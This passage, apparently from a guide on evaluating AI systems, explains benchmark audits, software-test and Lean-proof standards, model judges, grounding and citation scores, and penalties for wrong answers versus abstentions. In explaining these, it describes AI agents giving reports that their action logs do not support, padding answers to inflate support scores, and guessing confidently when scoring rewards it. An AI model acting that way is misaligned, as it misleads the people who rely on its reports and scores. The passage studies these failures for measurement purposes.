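The easiest place to start an audit is with tasks that good systems fail. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that agents almost never passed, and for tasks that stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones. They then gave two model judges the instructions, the log of the agent's actions and the stored answer, and asked whether the agent should have passed, without revealing whether it had. Finally, they checked the tasks by hand.

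An audit of failures will mostly find keys that are too strict. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any question on which every model agrees with a wrong key. The evaluator should therefore also check a random sample of passes, preferably with experts who work out their own answers before seeing the key.

Auditors make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their work with an earlier expert review of 100 of the same questions and disagreed on one, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This is a good reason to publish every change with an explanation, as Cuadron and colleagues did, and to rescore all systems on the revised version.

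### Software tests

Programmers already use automatic tests to check their work, so such tests are a natural standard for coding agents. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a real problem from an open-source project and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch counts as correct if the project's tests then pass.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares this standard with the judgement of people who maintain such projects. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI patches' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned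 down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their patches after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of patches rejected may be different today.

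Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that one too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, some instructions are incomplete or misleading, and some tests check so little that a partial solution passes. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names that the original programmer chose.

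The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Some of those passes may be good solutions, but the score doesn't show how many.

### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Its small core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it sounds.

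This makes Lean much stricter than a reader. Several AI reviews of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) missed gaps in its arguments. The gaps became apparent when GPT-5.6-Sol translated the paper into Lean, and the model then repaired them.

Lean checks only the formal text of a proof. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) had a complete formal proof before its mathematicians noticed a gap in the informal draft. They had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to find out why it worked. Aristotle, the AI system that wrote the Lean proof, had replaced the faulty step with a correct one. If they had published the original draft with the Lean file, the draft would have been wrong even though the file was valid.

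A mismatch in the statement is more serious, because the proof may then establish a different result. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) documents one in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. Erdős conjectured that any finite Sidon set can be enlarged into a "perfect difference set modulo v", whose differences produce every nonzero remainder on division by v exactly once. An existing Lean version accidentally allowed v to be zero. A formal system can give division by zero a meaning, so a proof that relied on that case could have passed the checker without settling the conjecture. The mathematicians wrote their own statement, compared it carefully with what they meant, and proved several extra facts as consistency checks.

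Such mistakes are common. The Lean version came from a Google DeepMind project to translate open problems, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the project has fixed 291 mistranslated statements. In miniF2F, an older benchmark, some formal statements were impossible to prove and others were much easier than the original problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that after correction, models' accuracy rose on the statements that had been impossible and fell on those that had been too easy.

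Sometimes the original question is unclear. The published wording of Erdős problem 728 was vague, and when the AI system Aristotle solved it in January 2026, people weren't sure at first whether the proof addressed the version Erdős intended, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, has had to work out the most sensible reading of several, according to Quanta Magazine.

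With a sound statement, an evaluator can test systems even on questions nobody has answered. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove them in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. The evaluators didn't need to know the answers, because Lean can check whether a proof or a disproof is valid.

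### Events that haven't happened yet

Forecasting tests also use questions without known answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events. Forecasters submit probabilities, and the benchmark later scores them against what happened with an error measure called the Brier score. The answers can't leak into a model's training data because they don't exist when the model makes its forecast.

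Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. Others come from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and are about how those figures will change.

The drawback is that evaluators have to wait for results. A new system takes 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard, though it usually takes about ten to appear on a preliminary one based on the database questions. A forecast about next year can't be scored until then, and by that time the developer may have replaced the model. Evaluators also need many questions, because one event happening doesn't prove that 70% was a better forecast than 60%.

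In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. These included systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's ranked highest, and it also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The systems can search for news and combine several models, so the results don't show how well an ordinary chatbot would forecast.

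Whether a predicted event happened is objective, but the comparison with people is less certain. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of past forecasts. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm and has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026.

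The market questions have another problem, because forecasters receive the current market price and can do well by staying close to it. Dominus calculated in *The Copier Line* (2026) that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a system's forecasts add information beyond the market price.

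### Rubrics and model judges

An evaluator can't use a test program or a later event to grade the report on opening a branch in Leeds, but can ask experts to write a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. The criteria might be that the report compares rents, gives a source for each sales figure and considers what would happen if sales were 20% lower. Specific criteria make graders more consistent, but a report can meet all of them and still miss that a competitor is about to open next door.

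Experts are expensive, so evaluators often have a language model apply the rubric. The model's verdicts can vary from run to run, and so can the criteria if a model also writes them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found both problems in LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use tools. An evaluator should fix the rubric before testing and record the judging model and its instructions.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on cases that weren't used to develop the rubric, with similar numbers of cases from each category. Besides overall agreement, the evaluator should report at least recall, the share of real failures that the judge flags, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are real failures.

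A judge can have high overall agreement with experts and still be useless. If 1% of the refund assistant's replies are wrong, a judge that approves every reply agrees with the experts 99% of the time but catches no errors. Precision can also mislead when the test sample has a larger share of bad replies than real use does. Suppose a judge catches 90 of 100 bad replies and wrongly flags 10 of 100 good ones. Its precision on that sample is 90%, because 90 of its 100 flags are correct. At the same rates in real use, with 100 bad replies among 10,000, it would catch 90 bad replies but also flag 990 good ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

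Reviewers can also agree often and still disagree about the errors that matter most. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents flagged categories of problems, and a researcher reviewed their findings. Engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the categories the agents flagged. But the engineers said the main problem was that the tests checked too little for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An evaluator who relied on the agents would have underestimated how often bad solutions could pass.

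The evaluator should report how often the experts agree with each other. If two experts agree on only 80% of cases, a judge that agrees with one of them 80% of the time may be doing as well as a second expert. The evaluator should also check whether the judge favours long or confident answers, or answers from models like itself.

Some people object that if one model checks another, somebody then has to check the judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. This is convincing for tasks like checking whether an agent asked for identification before issuing a refund, but less so when judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it, as shown by the gaps that AI reviewers missed in the mathematics paper.

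### Human judgement in the standard

People write answer keys and rubrics, choose what software tests check, and decide what an ambiguous problem means. A critic could therefore say that an objective target still depends on human opinion, only applied when the test is designed instead of when the results are judged.

Someone who writes an answer key before the test can't be swayed by a system's friendly tone, and every system is graded against the same key. If the key is public, anyone can point out its errors. Cuadron and colleagues, for example, could point to the $150 certificate and the rule that forbade it. Nobody can correct a vote on Chatbot Arena this way, because a visitor who prefers the less accurate answer hasn't broken any rule.

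The answer key has to stay fixed during a test, but evaluators must be able to correct it afterwards. They can number each version and compare scores only within the same version. Publishing the whole key makes it easier for developers to train on the answers, so evaluators may prefer to publish the rules and some examples, and let outside auditors inspect the rest in private.

The objection is strongest where experts still disagree after discussing a case. If half of them think the Leeds report is too cautious and half think it is about right, no policy or proof can settle the matter. The evaluator can publish the rubric and how the experts split, but the score will still measure those experts' opinions.

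## Measuring whether claims are supported by sources

Nobody can write the correct Leeds report in advance, but an evaluator can check whether its sources support what it states. Such a test of grounding usually has four steps:

1. Split the report into claims that each state one thing. "Rents are rising and average £30 a square foot" becomes two claims.
2. Find the passage each claim relies on, in the page the report cites or the document the system received.
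3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent about it.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Suppose the report makes 12 claims. The sources support nine, contradict one and don't address the other two. If every claim except the contradicted one is true, the evaluator can give the report three very different scores.

| Score | Result | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
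| Share of claims with support | 9/12 = 75% | Showing how much a reader can confirm from the sources |
| Share of claims that are true | 11/12 = about 92% | Showing how often someone who acts on a claim without checking it will be right |
| Fail the report if any claim is contradicted | 0 | Documents in which one error could do serious harm, such as dosage instructions |

Measuring truth takes more work than measuring support, because the evaluator has to research the two unsupported claims elsewhere and check that the sources are right. If three of the supported claims came from an out-of-date price list and were now false, truth would fall to 8/12, or 67%, while support would stay at 75%.

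Some evaluators give partial credit. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) gives a claim 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 if support is missing or uncertain. Partial credit is useful for comparing drafts, but it would be misleading for a claim about dosage that is only partly supported.

### The "according to" test

The judging step requires a definition of support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed one called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement meets this standard if the system supplies a source and an ordinary reader would agree that the statement is true according to that source.

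The reader first has to know what s means. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "He was 25 years old." The reply's meaning depends on the conversation, so the rater assesses the full version, "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released," which linguists call an explicature. If the source gives Harrison's birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, the statement passes, even though the source never mentions his age.

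Rashkin and colleagues had five people rate each answer in two stages. Raters first decided whether they could understand the answer without seeing the source, which might have helped them fill in gaps that would confuse a user. If they could, they then checked the answer against the source, and a single unsupported detail made the whole answer fail.

Both stages affect the score. In one test, raters could understand only 43% of a small language model's answers but judged 82.6% of those attributable, so about 36% of its answers passed both stages. AIS deliberately leaves out whether the source is trustworthy, which Rashkin and colleagues say evaluators should measure separately.

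### FActScore

A pass or fail for a whole answer treats one mistake in 30 claims the same as 20. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split answers into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score for an answer y is

f(y) = (facts in y that the chosen source supports) / (all facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because they roughly fit these assumptions. A report on whether to open a branch would fit them badly because its facts differ in importance, with the rent mattering more than the street's history.

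In 2023 ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Both scores are long out of date, but the study's finding about citations is still a useful warning. Perplexity attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so readers could learn almost nothing from a citation about whether Wikipedia supported the sentence.

Two people labelling the same facts agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which model wrote the biography. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers, the best of which came within two percentage points of the human score for each model. Wrongly accepted facts could cancel out wrongly rejected ones, so a checker could come this close while misjudging more than 2% of facts. ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at judging individual facts, yet it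 often gave a less accurate overall score because most of its mistakes were in the same direction. A checker whose mistakes cancel out can still be used to compare models, but flagging false sentences for a reader requires accurate individual verdicts.

FActScore also doesn't penalise omissions. One of the paper's examples, a biography of Mary I of England, is accurate but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts per answer and how often the model declines to answer. By their count, GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37, with similar precision.

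### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind test that gives the model a source instead of making it find one. The test has 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document and an instruction to use nothing else. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, and average about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), with a maximum of 32,000. An answer passes only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. The researchers left out requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles those.

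A model could pass easily by saying almost nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might give the useless answer that the company "faced challenges", which the annual report would support. Model judges therefore also check whether each answer addresses the request, and count it as a failure if it doesn't. In the original version, an answer was disqualified only if all three judges agreed. Disqualifying these answers lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%. The filter is crude, because individual judges matched human labels on only 67% to 70% of a test set, and always choosing the more common label would have matched about 67%.

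About half the requests, 859, are private so that developers can't train on them. In December 2025 Google added three tests to form a suite. Models answer questions with a search tool in FACTS Search, from memory in FACTS Parametric, and about images in FACTS Multimodal. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science, keeps the private questions and runs the tests. The suite has 3,513 public examples, and a model's overall score is the average of its four results.

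Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, give results for 15 models, including these four:

| Model | Grounding | Search | Parametric | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 63.2% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% | 30.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

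Of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on grounding, which measures how well a model keeps to a given document. Its successor scored much higher on search and recall but about five points lower on grounding. The grounding score is therefore a better guide than the average for someone who needs summaries of contracts. In March 2026, Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Search test with 85.56% and the Parametric test with 78.93%.

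### How often the judges are wrong

The current grounding test uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and averages their scores. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. Gemini's verdicts matched the human ratings 75.9% of the time, and GPT-5's matched 71.6% of the time. Approving every answer would have matched about 79% of the time, because most of the answers were grounded.

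The two kinds of error can be calculated from the published precision and recall figures. People rated 252 answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers it passed | Grounded answers it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

If the judges made mistakes at these rates on the leaderboard, a model that never made an ungrounded claim would score only about 78%, and a model that made one in every answer would score about 42%. The best score, 74.2%, might then mean that about 90% of that model's answers were grounded.

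However, this correction is unreliable. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%, well below the supposed minimum of 42%, so the judges' error rates probably vary with the model that wrote the answer. The leaderboard's margin of error is two or three points for most models, but that accounts only for the limited number of questions, not for the judges' mistakes. The scores are therefore better for spotting large differences between models than for estimating how often any one model's answers are grounded.

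Models used as judges can also be biased towards their own answers. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Using judges from several companies reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, especially for models from companies that have no judge on the panel.

### Do citations support the text?

When a system finds its own sources, the evaluator also has to check that they exist and are relevant. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports on up to 130 questions, then checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the linked page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether the page supported the facts in that sentence.

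For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims they were cited for. GPT-5.4's links always worked and 93.7% of the pages it cited were relevant, yet those pages supported only 47.7% of its claims. A reader who clicks a few links to see whether they look right would miss most of these failures.

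Claims were less well supported when the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models had too much material to keep track of. Longer searches may also lead to more complicated claims, which are harder to match to a single page.

The study's method could make support look worse than it is. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover. It also checks each claim against one page at a time, so a comparison that draws on two pages could fail against both. A model made these judgments, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of them, too few to measure the model's error rate precisely.

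*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used a more lenient test on the summaries that appear above Google's search results, comparing each claim with all the pages the summary cited. Of 98,020 claims, 89.0% were consistent with the sources. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted at least one page, and the pages disagreed about 1.4%. Summaries averaged about 13 claims, so if every claim were equally and independently likely to have a problem, only about a fifth of summaries would have none. The real share without problems is probably higher, because problems are likely to cluster in certain summaries.

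Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where systems' citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another where the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. A buyer should ask what a "citation accuracy" score counts before comparing it with another.

### Where checking claims goes wrong

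Splitting a report into separate claims carelessly can change what they mean. "Sales rose 10% in the north" might become "Sales rose 10%", which the source doesn't support. Rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone, as AIS requires, helps to prevent this. The number of claims also affects the score, because one wrong date can produce several false claims if the report builds on it.

A number can appear in the source and still be wrong in the report. For example, if a report gives last year's revenue as this year's, the digits match but the claim is false. *NumTrace* (2026), a benchmark based on US financial filings, separately checks whether the digits and arithmetic match, whether the number refers to what the claim describes, and whether an authoritative source backs both. It uses fixed rules for these checks, so they don't depend on a model judge.

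Strict judges may reject a correct inference. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists three films' running times as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A system adds them and states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a rater has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. The evaluator should decide beforehand how much arithmetic and background knowledge a judge may use, and test the judge on some valid inferences.

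A system can also raise its support score by padding its answer with easily supported claims. If the Leeds report added 18 claims like "Leeds is in England", its support would rise from 75% to 27/30, or 90%, without fixing any unsupported claims. Padding also weakens spot checks. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies audits that check a few randomly chosen claims and pass the answer if all of them have support. If one claim out of n is false and the auditor checks b of them, the chance of missing it is 1 − b/n. Checking five claims misses it half the time in a 10-claim answer, but 94% of the time in an 80-claim answer. To address this, an evaluator can check the claims that matter most to the decision and sample more claims from longer answers.

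These checks don't help if the source is poor. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports a study in which 71.4% to 86.3% of the sources AI assistants used were credible, depending on the assistant and topic. In another study it covers, a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-generated page may be accurate, but a page that another model wrote without evidence adds little support for a claim. The evaluator can list acceptable sources in advance or score source quality separately.

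### Forethought's "pedantic mode"

An answer can mislead even when sources support every claim in it. "Sales fell after the new manager arrived" may be true, but many readers will take it to mean that the manager caused the fall. To catch such cases, *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes extracting every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, including implied ones, and checking each against sources. A model in "pedantic mode" would score well for precise, accurate wording and lose points for any statement that could be read as false.

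This would be one of several tests of what Forethought calls epistemic virtues. An evaluator could test for bias by swapping the company or ideology in an otherwise identical question and checking whether the answer changes. Swapping the user's apparent opinion in the same way would test for sycophancy. Other tests would cover thoroughness, clarity and whether stated probabilities match outcomes. Forethought suggests publishing the results as rankings that journalists can use, and starting with a single test, such as pedantic mode in a few subject areas.

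Deciding which readings are reasonable is difficult. Almost any sentence can mislead someone, so a model might learn to add too many qualifications to its answers. Forethought's clarity test should help by penalising hedging that hides what the model is committing to, but evaluators would have to decide how to balance clarity against the risk of misleading readers. Forethought also suggests changing the methods from time to time so that developers can't train for the test, although this would make scores from different years harder to compare. It accepts that a perfect test of epistemic virtue is a long way off and argues that an imperfect one would still be useful. This seems right for pedantic mode, since existing grounding tests mostly don't measure what an answer implies.

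### Checking an agent's report against its logs

When an agent finishes a job, it usually reports what it did. The refund assistant might write, "I checked the order, confirmed that the parcel arrived on 3 May and refunded $40." An evaluator can split this report into claims and compare them with the log of the agent's actions. If the log has no record of the assistant looking up the delivery date, its claim to have confirmed the date is false, even if the parcel did arrive on 3 May.

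*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, therefore judges separately whether the agent's own records support each claim and whether outside evidence verifies it, refutes it or leaves it open. The two verdicts help the shop choose a remedy. If the refund assistant guessed the delivery date correctly, the shop should make the assistant look dates up. If it copied a wrong date from the courier's website, the shop needs a better source of delivery data.

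When several agents share a job, their working notes can show where an error began. The reports in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) come from a system in which one agent plans the research, others take notes and another writes the text. Human annotators compare sentences in a report with the plan, the notes and the list of pages the agents verified. If the notes are right and the sentence is wrong, the writing agent introduced the error.

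A log entry showing that the assistant called the payment tool doesn't prove that the customer received $40, so the evaluator should also check the payment provider's records. A log can also be incomplete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing is missing, even if nobody has altered it. Their example is the claim that a person approves every external email. An agent's own log might list 40 emails and 40 approvals, but only an independent record, such as the mail server's, could show whether the agent sent a 41st.

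## Scoring wrong answers, abstentions and stated confidence

A system that has no evidence for an answer can abstain, meaning it says that it doesn't know. Most tests score an abstention the same as a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that this scoring is one reason language models still hallucinate, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods.

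In their account, models first learn to produce plausible falsehoods while learning to predict text. Developers then reduce this tendency but don't eliminate it, partly because the scores they use to compare models reward guessing.

### Errors from pretraining

In this first stage, called pretraining, a model can learn patterns in text, such as spelling rules, from many examples. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess it. For *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint of the same work, the researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

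To show that some errors of this kind are unavoidable, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones, when half are valid. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. If the model has never seen the answer to a question, it can only guess when sorting, so it gets half wrong. It should therefore be wrong nearly every time it answers such a question.

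For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

According to the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the unavoidable errors come from facts the model has never seen, not from forgetting facts it has seen only once. Facts seen once matter because their share is a good estimate of how much the model has yet to see. This statistical method goes back to Alan Turing. A system that memorised everything it saw, even once, would make close to the minimum number of errors.

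The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one correct answer with one way of writing it, and that this answer is equally likely to be any of the possible ones. The bound also subtracts a term for the number of possible wrong answers and another for the number of training examples, N. For birthdays, these terms are 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. Together they reduce the 20% in the example to about 18% with 100 million training examples, and to about 8% with one million.

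The bound's most important assumption is that the model's probabilities roughly match those in its training text. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would break this assumption, because the training text contains answers. Training after pretraining can push a model toward such replies, so the bound doesn't apply to finished products. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's general-audience summary of the preprint, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

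### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If it asks for someone's birthday, a model that picks a date at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that abstains has no chance. Guessing is therefore the best policy on this test, however unsure the model is.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for "I don't know". Even under WildBench's grading instructions, an honest "I don't know" might score lower than an answer with factual errors.

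Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how this can mislead a buyer. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to answer every question, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test was due to its abstentions.

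A developer who teaches a model to abstain may therefore see the model's headline score fall. This account of the incentive is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models results from it. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which has reasons to prefer an explanation that partly blames public benchmarks.

### The penalty rule

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If a system's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

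p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering pays when this is greater than zero, which happens when

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold t is zero, so every guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 raises t to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

Two hypothetical systems take the same 100-question test. System A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 45.

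| Penalty L | Threshold t | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 35 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | 5 |

A gave 10 more right answers than B and 35 more wrong ones. Only 22% of these 45 extra answers were right, so giving them improved A's score only if the threshold was below 22%, which corresponds to a penalty below about 0.29.

Evaluators write the same rule in different ways. One version, which Kalai and colleagues consider easier to understand, gives partial credit of t for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, a system should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a version that gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong answer loses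 0.85.

Rewarding abstention while penalizing wrong answers also works, but it makes the confidence threshold for answering less obvious. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 70%.

Human exams have long penalised wrong answers to discourage guessing, and C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions for recognition machines in 1970. Language models differ in that the evaluator can put the scoring rule in the question.

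### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. Students normally know whether an exam penalises wrong answers, and they use that to decide when to guess. A model given only the question has no information about whether a wrong answer carries no penalty or a large one.

To test the idea, they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the average score without this check and then with it.

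| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

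The check reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, as the first column shows, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty.

Two details make the result less striking. A penalty of 1 was enough to make the check worthwhile even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, as the second column shows. And when there was no penalty, the model in the open-rubric version of the check picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the small gains in the third column come from a second attempt at the question. Stating the rule still has a clear benefit, because it lets a model guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do.

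At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a system that abstained on every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

### Whether models follow the stated rule

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less response in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models that a wrong answer would lose them anything from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. These results may differ from Kalai's because Kalai and colleagues told models the threshold itself, while a model that knows only the penalty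 has to work the threshold out. The two studies also mostly used different models.

A rise in abstentions doesn't prove that a model is following its confidence threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold.

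Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that percentage with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Kalai's experiment suggests that larger models may do better. An evaluator can test a model by asking it the same questions at several thresholds. A model that declines a question at 75% but answers it at 90% isn't applying the rule consistently.

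### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An evaluator can also ask the system for its confidence in each answer and apply the threshold to those figures. This works only if the figures are good in two ways.

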